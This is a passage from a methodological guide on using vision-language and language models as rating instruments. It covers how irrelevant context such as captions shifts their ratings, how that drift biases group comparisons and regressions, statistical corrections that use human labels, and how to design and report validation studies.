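| None | +0.33 | 1.44 | +1.33 | 1.78 |
| Fitted beside white images (−0.33) | 0 | 1.40 | +1.00 | 1.55 |
| Fitted beside photographs (−1.33) | −1.00 | 1.72 | 0 | 1.19 |

The correction fitted beside photographs works well there, but beside white images it is worse than no correction at all.

A line has the same problem. Suppose a researcher fits it in context A and applies it to the same items in context B, where the average reading is higher by Δ. The corrected ratings are unbiased in A, and in B their bias is:

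h̄ + k(m̄ + Δ − m̄) − h̄ = kΔ

A correction with a slope above 1 therefore magnifies drift. The invented Model G compressed the scale by half, so its correction has a slope of 2 and would turn a context shift of one point into a bias of two points. A correction curve also gives only one corrected value for each reading. If a reading of 5 corresponds to an average human rating of 4.5 beside one kind of picture and 3.5 beside another, no single curve can correct both.

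Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify*, tested whether a correction fitted in one domain works in another, though only with text. Thirteen language models estimated the probability that an answer was correct in eight domains, including mathematics, coding and summarisation. Corrections transferred between domains made the estimates worse in 34% of cases. A simpler correction fitted to only 16 labelled answers from the new domain made them worse in 9%.

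The two corrections were of different types, so the gap doesn't come only from where the labels were collected. A new domain is also a larger change than a new picture beside the same word. But Afrin and Shihab prove that, without assumptions about how the two settings differ, no method can use unlabelled data alone to guarantee accurate probabilities in the new setting. A researcher who changes the context therefore needs at least a few new human ratings to check whether the old correction still works.

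## When does drift change a scientific or policy conclusion?

Drift can change a conclusion if it differs between the groups, places or periods that the researcher compares, but it does not affect the comparison if it moves every reading by the same amount.

### Shifts that cancel and shifts that don't

Let H₁ and H₂ be the average human ratings of two groups, and b₁ and b₂ the model's average signed error in each. The model reports averages of H₁ + b₁ and H₂ + b₂, so:

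reported gap = (H₂ + b₂) − (H₁ + b₁) = (H₂ − H₁) + (b₂ − b₁)

Only the difference in bias distorts the gap.

In an invented example, two districts both have a true safety rating of 5.0. The photographs of the first come from a mapping service, and those of the second come from property listings with captions that praise the neighbourhood. The model's ratings are 5.1 for the first district and 5.6 for the second, a difference of 0.5 points even though the true ratings are equal.

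Collecting more photographs makes the false gap between the districts look more certain. If the readings have a standard deviation of 1.5 points, the standard error of the gap is 1.5 × √(2/1,000) = 0.07 with 1,000 photographs per district and 0.02 with 10,000. This puts the false gap about 7 standard errors from zero with the smaller sample and 24 with the larger. Validating the readings on both districts together would hardly reveal the problem. If the errors within each district have a standard deviation of 1.0, the difference in average error between the districts raises the overall standard deviation only to 1.03.

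The same drift can hide a real difference. If the second district's true rating were 4.5, both districts would score 5.1. Drift can also look like change over time, for example if the captions appear only in recent listings.

Now suppose the city pays for better lighting in every district rated below 5.5. With the model's readings, the first district gets the money and the second doesn't, although people rate them the same. A shift shared by both districts could also change the decision, because the cut-off is fixed.

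### What happens in a regression

When the model's reading is the outcome in a linear regression, the algebra is the same. Each reading is the human rating plus an error, so every coefficient splits in two:

coefficient using readings = coefficient using human ratings + coefficient from regressing the errors on the same variables

Errors unrelated to the explanatory variables only make the estimates less precise, but errors related to those variables bias the estimates. In the example, each district has only one kind of photograph, so no regression can separate the effect of the captions from a real difference between the districts. If both districts had both kinds, adding a variable for the kind of photograph would remove a constant shift between the two kinds.

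When the model's reading is an explanatory variable, as in a study of how safety affects rents, even random errors cause bias. With one explanatory variable, they multiply the coefficient by sₕ²/(sₕ² + sₑ²), where sₕ is the standard deviation of the human ratings and sₑ that of the errors. If sₕ is 1.5 and sₑ is 1.0, the estimated effect is 69% of the true one. Drift can also create a false effect. If expensive flats have more flattering captions, the model will rate their streets as safer, and safety will seem to raise rents even if it doesn't.

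Ludwig, Mullainathan and Rambachan (2024), in *Large Language Models*, show how much such estimates can depend on the model and the prompt. They had five OpenAI models label financial headlines as positive, negative or neutral news for a company, using nine prompts each, then related the labels to its share price. For returns over ten days, the coefficient on a positive label was −1.58 at the 5th percentile of the model and prompt combinations and +1.19 at the 95th. The average return was 0.59. However, the regressions also included the model's estimate of how big the news was and its interaction with the label, so the coefficient describes news of zero size, which may exaggerate the spread.

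In a second test, the models labelled the topics of 10,000 bills in the US Congress. The estimated difference between Democratic and other sponsors in the share of their bills about government operations ranged from −1.4 to +0.3 percentage points, so its sign was uncertain. But Senate bills were 2.5 to 3.6 points more likely to be about public lands and water, a conclusion that would hold for almost any choice of model and prompt.

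*GPT as a Measurement Tool* (Asirvatham, Mokski and Shleifer, 2026) is more optimistic. It reports that GPT was generally indistinguishable from human evaluators across more than 1,000 annotation tasks and that the wording of the prompt mattered little. OpenAI supported the research and employs one of the authors. The two papers conflict less than they seem to, because high agreement on individual items does not show whether the remaining errors are related to the variable under study. Asirvatham and colleagues also warn that noisy labels can bias estimates unless researchers correct them with validation data.

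### Emotion in parliamentary videos

Licht (2025), in *Computational emotion analysis with multimodal LLMs*, followed the errors of multimodal models from individual ratings to a regression. The models rated how emotionally aroused a speaker was, meaning how animated or intense, regardless of whether the emotion was positive or negative. People had already rated two sets of recordings:

- **Actors in a laboratory.** In 1,248 clips, 24 actors say "Kids are talking by the door" or "Dogs are sitting by the door" with different emotions, at normal or strong intensity. Ten people rated each clip from 1 to 5.
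- **Politicians in parliament.** These are 595 short excerpts from Question Time in the Canadian House of Commons. Speakers often don't face the camera, and colleagues move behind them and interrupt. Licht converted the human ratings to a scale from 1 to 9.

The tests used 624 of the laboratory clips and 314 of the parliamentary excerpts. For the results below, the models were given three rated examples before each recording, and their scores are averages weighted by the probability of each answer. The last two columns come from a regression that also adjusts for party and age group, using about 326 parliamentary excerpts. Standard errors are in brackets.

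| | Pearson's r, actors | Pearson's r, parliament | Opposition minus government | Men minus women |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | | | 1.05 (0.28) | 0.07 (0.11) |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.67 | 0.43 | 1.04 (0.42) | −0.23 (0.17) |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.67 | 0.43 | 0.94 (0.37) | −0.23 (0.15) |
| Qwen3-Omni Instruct | 0.68 | 0.38 | 0.70 (0.30) | −0.14 (0.12) |
| Qwen3-Omni Thinking | 0.68 | 0.41 | 0.65 (0.31) | −0.17 (0.12) |
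| Qwen2.5-Omni-7B | 0.61 | 0.30 | 0.23 (0.27) | 0.37 (0.11) |

(For models with a reasoning mode, the correlations are from runs with little or no reasoning.)

A researcher who validated these models only on the actors would have expected them to match human ratings far better than they did in parliament. Noise in the human ratings explains little of the drop. The human ratings in parliament had a reliability of about 0.83, so removing this noise would raise a correlation of 0.43 only to 0.43/√0.83 = 0.47. Most excerpts also have human ratings between 4 and 6.5, and this narrow range may explain some of the rest because it makes the excerpts hard to tell apart.

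RMSE would again have been a poor guide to the best model, since scores near the human average keep it low. TowerVideo-2B had the lowest RMSE in parliament with three examples, 0.98, but its scores had a correlation of only 0.14 with the human ratings.

In the human ratings, opposition speakers were 1.05 points more aroused than government speakers. In Qwen2.5-Omni-7B's ratings, the difference was only 0.23 points and not statistically significant. The model also rated men as 0.37 points more aroused than women, a significant difference, compared with only 0.07 points in the human ratings. Both regressions use the same 326 excerpts, so subtracting the human coefficients from the model's gives the effect of the model's errors, which is −0.82 points for opposition speakers (0.23 − 1.05) and +0.30 points for men (0.37 − 0.07).

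All five models also exaggerated the effect of age. People rated speakers aged 45 to 54 as 0.33 points less aroused than younger ones, while the models rated them as 0.58 to 0.78 points less aroused.

The two Gemini models came close to the human result for opposition speakers despite their modest correlations. This is possible because errors on individual speeches can average out within each group. But with standard errors of about 0.4, the close match could also be luck. Without human ratings, nobody would have known which of the five models' results to rely on.

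Incidental context is an obvious possible cause of the errors, although the prompt told the models to ignore background noise and movement. To test this, Licht filtered the sound of 150 videos and replaced everything except the speaker with white. The correlation rose from 0.48 to 0.49 for Gemini 2.5 Flash and from 0.47 to 0.51 for Qwen2.5-Omni-7B, but fell from 0.49 to 0.45 for Gemini 3 Flash. These changes are well within the margin of error, so most of the error probably has another cause, perhaps the speakers' posture. The models are also much less capable than those of late 2026, which may rate such videos better. The cause of the errors makes no difference to the regression.

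### Subtracting the average error

Researchers can remove bias from an average by having people rate a random sample of the items. For each group:

corrected average = average reading of all items − average signed error in the human-rated sample

Suppose people rate 100 randomly chosen photographs from each of the two invented districts, and the signed errors have a standard deviation of 1.0. The standard error of each district's average error is then 1.0/√100 = 0.1, and the standard error of the difference between the two averages is √(0.1² + 0.1²) = 0.14.

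The sample will not give exactly the true biases of 0.1 and 0.6. If it gives 0.15 and 0.58, the results are:

| | First district | Second district | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model's average | 5.10 | 5.60 | 0.50 |
| Average signed error in the sample | 0.15 | 0.58 | 0.43 |
| Corrected average | 4.95 | 5.02 | 0.07 |

If there are so many photographs that the model's averages add almost no uncertainty, the 95% confidence interval for the corrected gap runs from about −0.21 to +0.35. The researcher can now rule out a gap of 0.5, but not one of 0.2. Halving the standard error would take four times as many human ratings. Unlike recalibration, the correction changes only the averages, so the errors in the readings of individual photographs remain.

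The researcher could also ignore the model and compare the 200 human ratings directly. If the ratings have a standard deviation of 1.5, the standard error of the gap would be 1.5 × √(2/100) = 0.21. Reaching 0.14 without the model would take 225 human ratings per district instead of 100. But simple subtraction is more precise than using the human ratings alone only when the model's errors vary less than those ratings do.

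### Prediction-powered inference

Statisticians call this approach prediction-powered inference. *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026) gives a version with an adjustable weight λ on the model:

estimate = λ × (average reading of the unlabelled items) + average of (human rating − λ × reading) in the labelled sample

Setting λ = 0 uses only the human ratings, and λ = 1 gives the subtraction above. The estimate is unbiased for any fixed λ, even if the model is badly biased. With a well-chosen λ, it is at least as precise as the human ratings alone.

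The gain depends on the correlation r between the readings and the human ratings. With a very large number of unlabelled items and the best λ, the variance is (1 − r²) times the variance from the human ratings alone. A correlation of 0.9 therefore reduces the variance as much as collecting 5.3 times as many human ratings would, but a correlation of 0.43, like Gemini's in parliament, is equivalent to only 23% more ratings. Poor readings save the researcher very little work, although they do not invalidate the result.

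*Allocating Human Oversight in AI-Enabled Analytics* (2026) explains that the correction works because the labelled and unlabelled items come from the same population, so the model's bias is the same in both on average. *Demystifying Prediction Powered Inference* (2026) adds that the model must not have learned from the human ratings used for the correction. If it had, its errors on those items would look too small, and the confidence intervals would be too narrow.

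### Design-based supervised learning

Researchers may want to label some items more often than others, such as photographs from a small district. Egami, Hinck and colleagues (2023), in *Using Imperfect Surrogates for Downstream Inference*, developed a method for this called design-based supervised learning. It first trains a statistical model to predict the human label from the language model's label and other information about the item. To keep an item's own label from influencing its prediction, the method splits the data into parts and predicts each part using the labels from the others. It then replaces each outcome with:

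prediction + (R/π) × (human label − prediction)

R is 1 if a person labelled the item and 0 otherwise, and π is the probability that the researcher selects it for labelling. If π is 0.1, each labelled item represents ten items. Suppose ten photographs have a predicted rating of 6.0, and a person gives one of them a 5.0. That photograph's value becomes 6.0 + 10 × (5.0 − 6.0) = −4.0, while the other nine stay at 6.0. A safety rating of −4.0 makes no sense for a single photograph, but the average of the ten is (9 × 6.0 − 4.0)/10 = 5.0, which matches the human rating.

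The researcher must know each item's probability of being selected for human labeling (π), and that probability must always be above zero. If so, and if the human labels are accurate, the estimates are reliable in large samples however biased the language model is. Without the correction, even fairly accurate model labels can produce misleading results. In a simulation by Egami and colleagues, 95% confidence intervals based on model labels that were 90% accurate contained the true value only 40% of the time.

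### Correcting a regression

Ludwig and colleagues describe a simple correction for linear regressions in which the model's label is the outcome. The researcher regresses the labels on the explanatory variables, then regresses the errors on the same variables in a random human-labelled sample, and subtracts the second set of coefficients from the first. (Their printed formula has a plus sign, but the text says to subtract.)

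They tested this on the bills in Congress, for which trained people had already labelled the topics. Each simulation drew 5,000 bills and used the human labels for only 250 of them. They repeated this 1,000 times for every combination of topic, explanatory variable, model and prompt. The next table shows how often the 95% confidence intervals contained the coefficient based on human labels for all 10,000 bills:

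| | Uncorrected, median | Uncorrected, 5th percentile | Corrected, median | Corrected, 5th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 92% | 64% | 93% | 90% |
| GPT-5-nano | 78% | 39% | 93% | 91% |

Many regressions that used GPT-4o's labels would have been fine without a correction, but a researcher needs human labels to find out which ones. The corrected estimates were more precise than estimates from the 250 human labels alone, and samples of 125 gave similar results.

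Correction also limits the damage if researchers try many prompts and report the one they like best. After correction, every prompt gives an estimate of the same quantity, so the results should differ only through sampling error. A researcher can still pick the most convenient estimate, but from a much narrower range. Ludwig and colleagues suggest using the human-labelled sample to choose the model and prompt as well. Separate labels seem safer for that choice, because a prompt chosen for its small errors in one sample will probably have larger errors elsewhere.

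### Newer methods and correction without human labels

Recent extensions try to make better use of the same human labels. *Beyond Hard Labels* (2026) uses the probability the model gives each label instead of only the most likely label, and *Beyond Point Predictions* (2026) does something similar for ratings and other outcomes. *Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) provides formulas for the number of human labels a study needs.

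Egami and Shin (2026), in *Debiased Inference for AI-Generated Data without Gold-Standard Labels*, replace the human labels with labels from at least three models. Their method estimates each model's error rates from the pattern of agreement among the models. It assumes that the models make errors independently of one another, given an item's true label and recorded features.

They tried it on 1,412 online complaints in China, to see whether officials were less likely to report a complaint to their superiors if it accused the prefecture of wrongdoing. Expert labels for all the complaints gave a coefficient of −1.04. The other estimates were:

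| | Coefficient | How often 95% intervals contained −1.04 |
|---|---|---|
| One model's labels, uncorrected | −1.87 to −0.39 | 15–57% |
| Design-based supervised learning, 500 expert labels | −1.28 | 98% |
| Three models, no expert labels | −0.84 | 86% |

The three models had similar accuracy scores, but the largest uncorrected estimate was almost five times the smallest. Combining the models without expert labels worked much better than relying on any one of them, but the resulting intervals still missed the true value too often.

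Drift particularly threatens this method because a misleading caption can lead every model to make the same mistake. Researchers can account for this if they record which items had such captions, but not if the shared cause is unknown. Ludwig and colleagues doubt that errors from different models or prompts are ever independent enough, and recommend collecting human labels instead. Egami and Shin also recommend human labels when the independence assumption is in serious doubt. A majority vote is no substitute for them, since in their simulation of political advertisements, 95% intervals based on the vote of 15 imperfect labels contained the true value only 54% of the time.

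### Where correction fails

The sample has to be random within each group that the researcher compares. Suppose the raters in the example skip photographs with long captions because those take longer to rate, and the model overrates those photographs most. The sample might then show an average error of 0.2 in the second district instead of 0.6. The corrected gap would be 0.4, with a confidence interval of about 0.12 to 0.68 that wrongly excludes zero.

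A random sample can also fail if the researcher uses it badly. Subtracting the average error across both districts, 0.35, would change the reported ratings to 4.75 and 5.25 but leave the false gap between them unchanged. Choosing which items to label based on earlier answers is another problem, because most versions of prediction-powered inference assume a sampling plan that does not depend on those answers. *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (2026) describes extensions that allow this dependence.

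Like recalibration, these corrections can fail in a context missing from the labelled sample, for example if the city later adds photographs from a tourism website. Egami and colleagues explicitly exclude such cases. The same problem arises if the researcher gives the model captions for only the unlabelled photographs, or if the provider updates the model after the labelling.

Finally, correction replaces the model's bias with that of the human raters. If the captions also lead people to overrate the second district by 0.2 points, the corrected gap will settle at 0.2, and more ratings will make that estimate more precise without removing the error. Raters should therefore see the photographs without captions if the study is about the streets, and the listings as readers see them if it is about the impression the listings make.

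The parliamentary speeches show how much this choice can matter. One group rated the speeches from video and another from transcripts. The two groups' average ratings correlated at 0.71 for sentiment but only 0.12 for arousal, presumably because transcripts leave out the voice and face. Using the transcript ratings to correct a model's ratings of the videos would therefore estimate how much arousal people perceive in the transcripts, not in the videos, however large and random the sample.

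## How should a validation study be designed?

A validation study is most useful if it tests the model on the kinds of items and contexts that researchers will later give it. Suppose a city wants a VLM to rate how safe its streets look, from 0 to 10. Some photographs come from a mapping service, and others come from property listings with captions. The study could follow eight steps:

1. Define the property and the intended use. Here the property is how safe a street looks to residents, and the use is comparing the average ratings of districts.
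2. List the contexts expected in use, such as a photograph alone, a photograph with a caption, or several photographs in one request.
3. Decide for each context whether it should change the answer. A caption that praises the kitchen shouldn't, but one that mentions broken street lights might.
4. Sample items from the whole scale, including streets that look very safe or very unsafe.
5. Choose controls that rule out other explanations for a shift.
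6. Collect human ratings of the same items in the same contexts.
7. Fix the analysis before looking at the results.
8. Report the results with everything another researcher would need to repeat the study.

The definition should state what the concept covers, for example whether safety includes traffic or only crime. Desai and colleagues note that a detailed definition in the prompt sometimes makes a model less accurate, but researchers still need one to judge whether the model's readings match the concept. Researchers should also label some items themselves, because their disagreements will show where the definition is unclear.

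If only 5% of streets look very unsafe, a random sample of 100 will contain about five of them. A researcher can include more, but then has to weight the results to match the real proportions before reporting an average error.

A good control changes one thing at a time. da Silva and Eicher (2026), in *Measuring the Cross-Lingual Comprehension Gap*, asked five models the same questions about 150 articles and changed only the language of the article. The models always replied in English, so poor writing in other languages could not lower their scores. Scores averaged 0.456 with English articles and were 0.078 lower with articles in 16 other languages. For the captions, an unrelated caption of the same length would be a useful control, because it would show whether adding any text at all shifts the ratings. Repeating identical requests would show how much the ratings vary by chance.

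### Checking that a context is neutral

Wu, Jiang and Aragam (2026), in *Is This Your Final Answer?*, tested whether language models keep their answers when an irrelevant sentence comes before the question. For example, they put "Many tourists visited the ancient castle during the weekend" before a sum about visitors to Buckingham Palace. GPT-4.1 wrote the sentences, and the researchers checked them in three ways:

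- **Neutrality.** They collected 30 answers with an added sentence and 30 without for each question in a statistics test, using 26 models. The difference in the number of correct answers centred near zero for every model, so the sentences did not generally give away the answer or mislead.
- **Topic.** Another model saw only the added sentences and guessed what kind of test they came from. It was right about 96% of the time.
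- **Variety.** They discarded any sentence that was too similar to an earlier one.

Wu and colleagues acknowledge that the neutrality check does not prove that each sentence is neutral. A sentence could help with some questions and mislead on others, and these effects would cancel out. The results for a single question are also noisy. If a model is right half the time, the difference in the number of correct answers between two sets of 30 has a standard deviation of √(2 × 30 × 0.25) = 3.9, so a change of seven could easily be due to chance.

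When the aim is to measure drift, this check would also reject a caption that raised every model's ratings, although that is the effect the researcher wants to find. The check also needs correct answers, which questions about impressions don't have. For those questions, a few people could read the caption without the photograph and say whether it contains anything relevant. The researcher can then test whether adding the caption leaves human ratings almost unchanged.

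### Testing the model alone

Some faults show up without human ratings, so it makes sense to look for them before recruiting anyone. Choi, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory*, adapted a method from educational testing that separates the difficulty of an exam question from the ability of the student. Here, each wording of the prompt takes the place of an exam question, and each rated item takes the place of a student. The probability that item j gets a rating of at least k with wording p is:

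P(rating ≥ k) = 1 / {1 + exp[−αₚ(θⱼ − βₚₖ)]}

θⱼ is the item's underlying quality as the model judges it, and is the same for every wording. βₚₖ is the quality at which a rating of k or higher becomes more likely than not, and αₚ is how sharply the ratings respond to quality. Suppose α is 2 and the threshold for the top rating is 0.5. An item with a quality of 0.5 then has a 50% chance of getting the top rating. If a rewording raises the threshold to 1.0, the chance falls to 27%, although the item's quality is the same.

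Choi and colleagues made three variants of each prompt, with typing errors, extra line breaks or synonyms. They used the fitted model to separate three faults:

- **Prompt sensitivity.** For each wording, they measured how much quality varies among items with the same rating. The coefficient of variation, C_V, is the standard deviation of this figure across wordings divided by its mean. They accept values below 0.1.
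- **Poor use of the scale.** If a model rates nearly everything 4, its ratings reveal little about quality, and the estimates of θ are uncertain. Marginal reliability is Var(θ̂) / [Var(θ̂) + average squared uncertainty], where θ̂ is the estimated quality. They accept values above 0.7.
- **Disagreement with people.** They compared estimates of θ from the model's ratings with estimates from human ratings. One figure compares the distance between the lowest- and highest-rated items, and another, the Wasserstein distance, measures how far apart the two distributions of quality are.

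They tested seven models from 2024 and 2025. For ratings of generated images, C_V ranged from 0.16 to 1.32 and reliability from 0.80 to 0.96, so the models told images apart well with any one wording but were sensitive to changes in it. On a yes/no question about whether a chatbot's reply was understandable, some models were not very sensitive to wording, but all seven told replies apart poorly, with reliability of only 0.34 to 0.53.

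The two faults also had different fixes. In tests on chatbot replies, more detailed instructions generally reduced prompt sensitivity, while switching from a three-point to a five-point scale raised reliability to at least 0.90. The image ratings used an 11-point scale and the text ratings used scales of at most five points, so scale length may explain part of the difference between the image and text results.

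Neither C_V nor the Wasserstein distance is enough alone. If a rewording raises every rating by one point, C_V does not change, because the same items still share a rating. The thresholds βₚₖ do change, so a test for drift should compare them too. The Wasserstein distance does not depend on which item received which rating, so it could be zero for a model that ranks the items in reverse. Choi and colleagues also correlated the models' ratings with human ratings item by item. The correlations were 0.2 to 0.5 for text but close to zero for images, which suggests that the models and people were judging different qualities of the images.

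### Collecting human ratings

To calculate the excess shift (Δ − Δ_H), researchers need human ratings of the items in both contexts. As in the word study by Jiang and colleagues, each person should rate some streets with captions and others without, but never the same street both ways. The order should be random for each person, so that tiredness affects the ratings in both contexts equally.

The 50 participants in that study took 6.7 minutes on average and earned about £12 an hour, so the 5,000 ratings cost less than £70 in pay. For a task this simple, cost is a weak reason not to collect human ratings.

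The precision of the average human shift depends on the number of ratings. If s is the standard deviation of individual ratings of the same item in the same context, k the number of raters per item and context, and n the number of items, then:

standard error = s × √[2/(kn)]

If ratings have a standard deviation of 1.5 and each item gets five raters per context, the standard error of the average shift between two contexts is about 0.04 for 500 items and 0.13 for 50. These figures assume that all ratings are independent. They also assume either that the context has the same effect on every item or that the researcher cares only about these particular items. If the true shift varies between items with a standard deviation of 0.5, the standard errors rise to 0.05 and 0.15.

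Ratings by the same person are not independent, because some people are more generous than others and some react more strongly to the context. Suppose these differences have standard deviations of 0.6 and 0.5 points, in addition to the 1.5 points of other variation. With 5,000 ratings of 500 items, the standard error would be:

| | Standard error |
|---|---|
| All ratings independent | 0.04 |
| 250 people, 20 ratings each, half in each context | 0.05 |
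| 50 people, 100 ratings each, half in each context | 0.08 |
| 50 people, 100 ratings each, all in one context | 0.20 |

The last design is the worst because the two contexts have different raters, so differences in generosity don't cancel out. For the same total number of ratings, recruiting more people and asking each for fewer ratings makes the result more precise. These differences between people are invented, but they show why the number of raters matters. With a standard error of 0.08, for example, LLaVA 1.5's excess shift of 0.11 in the word study would not be statistically significant.

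*Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling* (2026) found a similar effect in real ratings. P-values rose when the analysis accounted for how each rater behaved across items. For one error measure, the best number of raters per item rose from 40 to 100 in one dataset and from 9 to 20 in a dataset of toxicity ratings.

Disagreement between raters also limits how strongly a model's scores can be expected to correlate with the average human rating. If T is the variance of true differences between items and N is the variance of individual ratings around an item's true value, the reliability of an average of k ratings is T/(T + N/k). Even a perfect model's expected correlation with that average is only the square root of the reliability. With five raters whose individual ratings have a standard deviation of 1.5 around the true value, the limit is 0.91 if the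 items' true values have a standard deviation of 1.44, but only 0.60 if it is 0.5. A correlation of 0.55 would be poor in the first case and close to the limit in the second.

People who disagree about scores may still agree on comparisons. When da Silva and Eicher asked people to rate the models' answers, the raters agreed very little (Krippendorff's α below 0.154). But when people compared two answers to the same question and had a preference, they chose the one based on the language with more digital resources 61.6% of the time, which supports the direction of the effect but not its size.

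### Fixing the analysis in advance

Before collecting data, researchers should write down the main measure, the comparisons, the rule for invalid answers and the largest shift they would consider negligible. The measure should depend on whether the model's intended use requires correct rankings or correct scores. If they try several prompts, they should choose one using a separate sample. Desai and colleagues found eight papers that refined prompts by informal trial and error against reference labels.

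**Permutation tests.** Jiang and colleagues used a paired sign-flip test. To test the excess shift, the researcher subtracts the human shift from the model's shift for each item and averages the differences. If there is no real excess, each difference is about equally likely to be positive or negative. The researcher flips the signs at random thousands of times and counts how often the resulting average is at least as far from zero as the observed average. This test treats the items as independent and does not account for the same person rating many of them.

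**Resampling.** A bootstrap can account for both. The researcher draws items and raters at random with replacement, recalculates the excess shift and repeats this thousands of times. The middle 95% of the results form a confidence interval. Related items should stay together, so da Silva and Eicher resampled whole articles rather than individual questions. A study of street photographs could similarly resample whole streets or neighbourhoods.

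A study with five models, four contexts and three groups of items has 60 comparisons. If no context has any effect, about three of these will still be significant at the 5% level by chance. Jiang and colleagues used the Benjamini–Hochberg correction, which limits the expected share of false findings among the significant results. It sorts the m p-values from smallest to largest, finds the largest k for which the k-th p-value is at most 0.05 × k/m, and treats the first k results as significant. For example, with p-values of 0.003, 0.015, 0.025, 0.045 and 0.30, the cutoffs are 0.01, 0.02, 0.03, 0.04 and 0.05, so only the first three results are significant, although the fourth p-value is also below 0.05.

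**Equivalence tests.** Researchers need an equivalence test, like the one Chen used for blurred photographs, because a non-significant shift is not enough to show stability. The usual version, two one-sided tests, requires the whole 90% confidence interval to lie within a margin chosen in advance. *Direct Preference Density Alignment for Conversational Audio Equalization* (2026) applied it to ratings of two audio systems on a five-point scale, with a margin of ±0.25. The difference was 0.115 with a standard error of 0.069, so the interval ran from about 0.00 to 0.23 and the systems counted as equivalent.

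*Using Large Language Models as Low-Cost Statistical Estimators for Human-Response Data* (2026) applies the same test to the difference between a model's effect and the human effect, which here is the excess shift. The standard error has to include the uncertainty in both effects. Even if the model's shift were known exactly, a study with 50 items and a human standard error of 0.13 would have a 90% interval of ±0.22. With a margin of 0.25, a model that shifted exactly as people do would pass only about one time in six. With 500 items and a standard error of 0.04, it would almost always pass.

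*Can We Hide Machines in the Crowd?* (2025) sets the margin as a fraction of the variability between people, which makes the test easier to pass when people disagree more. A margin based on the intended use seems better. If the city would act on a difference of 0.5 points between districts, an excess shift of 0.4 is hardly negligible, however much people disagree. *Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026) used a margin of 5 percentage points to compare models and repeated the test with 3 and 7, which shows whether the conclusion depends on the margin.

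### Invalid answers, repeated runs and new versions

Researchers should count invalid answers separately in each context. Desai and colleagues describe one study that discarded items blocked by a content filter and another that repeated the request until the model gave a number. Either approach can bias a comparison if one context leads to more refusals. If 6% of the readings on a seven-point scale are missing in one context, the missing readings could change the average shift by up to 0.06 × 6 = 0.36 points. The rule for extracting a rating from an answer can also cause errors. Jiang and colleagues used the first number in each answer, so "On a scale from 1 to 7, I would say 5" would count as a 1.

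The number of repeated runs needed depends on how the results will be used. Wu and colleagues found that their results stabilised after about 20 answers per question, and they used 30 to be safe. Fewer are enough for an average over many items. If identical requests give readings with a standard deviation of 0.3, and 500 items are run once in each of two contexts, variation between runs gives the average shift a standard error of only 0.3 × √(2/500) ≈ 0.02. For a single street run once in each context, the standard error would be 0.42.

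Requests for the different contexts should be sent in random order. If all the photographs without captions are sent in March and all those with captions in April, a version change in between will look like drift caused by the captions. It also helps to keep a fixed set of human-rated items and send it again whenever the model is used. If the readings change, or the provider announces a new version, the earlier validation may no longer hold.

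### Earlier labels and cheaper checks

Desai and colleagues found in their review that agreement with existing labels was the most common form of validation, used for 39 of 50 measurement tasks. They warn that relying on it alone "risks laundering past poor conceptualizations and measurement choices into future systems". If earlier raters judged safety partly by the residents' ethnicity, a model with the same prejudice would agree closely with them. In seven papers, the reference labels came from an off-the-shelf computer program, and five of these mostly did not test the program on their own task.

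To find such problems, researchers need evidence other than human labels. Using neighbourhood safety in survey responses as an example, Desai and colleagues suggest checking whether the scores correlate with working street lamps, and whether the model wrongly finds safety concerns in responses that criticise a neighbourhood for other reasons. Published labels may also have been in the model's training data, so new ratings are safer.

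Not every project needs a full study. *AltRA-Test* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026) proposes a smaller check that often requires only about 100 items with three human ratings each. The test repeatedly draws a random sample of items, calculates the agreement (α) among the three human ratings of each item, then replaces one of the three with the model's rating and recalculates α. The model passes if the test shows that the replacement raises disagreement (1 − α) by less than 10%. For example, if the human raters' α is 0.60, the new α has to be reliably above 0.56.

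In simulations with 100 items, 88% of models more accurate than the human raters passed the test, as did fewer than 5% of less accurate models. On 20 real datasets of text, images, audio and video, models passed in 35% of 201 cases with the default prompting method and in 47% with the best of up to five methods. The 47% is probably a little too high, because the best method was chosen on the same data.

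Models that answered at random began to pass the check when human agreement was below 0.1, so Omar, Dror and colleagues recommend an α of at least 0.2. A model can also pass by following the majority of raters while misrepresenting a minority. The check misses any bias the model shares with people, and it doesn't detect drift, because every item appears in only one context.

Comparing the model with human ratings in one context is enough when the context will stay the same, people agree reasonably well and their shared judgment is the right standard. If the context will vary but shouldn't matter, researchers can first give the model the same items in every context. If an equivalence test shows negligible shifts overall and within each important group of items, human ratings in one context are still enough. People need to rate the items in several contexts if the model's ratings shift noticeably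 or if the context should change the answer. If the goal is only to estimate an average or a regression coefficient, it may be better to spend the same money on human ratings of a random sample and use them to correct the estimate statistically.

### What to report

| Part of the study | What to report |
|---|---|
| Property and use | Definition, intended use, population whose judgment counts |
| Model | Exact version, dates, settings, number of runs |
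| Input | Full prompts, every context, image size and cropping, order of items |
| Contexts | Which should change the answer, and how neutrality was checked |
| Items | Source, number, sampling method, weights |
| Human ratings | Number of people, ratings per item and context, instructions, agreement |
| Invalid answers | Number in each context, rule for reading replies, effect of other rules |
| Accuracy | Signed error, absolute error and rank agreement in each context and group |
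| Shifts | Model shift, human shift and excess shift, with confidence intervals |
| Stability | Equivalence margin, reason for choosing it, result |
| Analysis | What was fixed in advance, how many comparisons, any later changes |
| Other evidence | Checks that do not rely on human labels |
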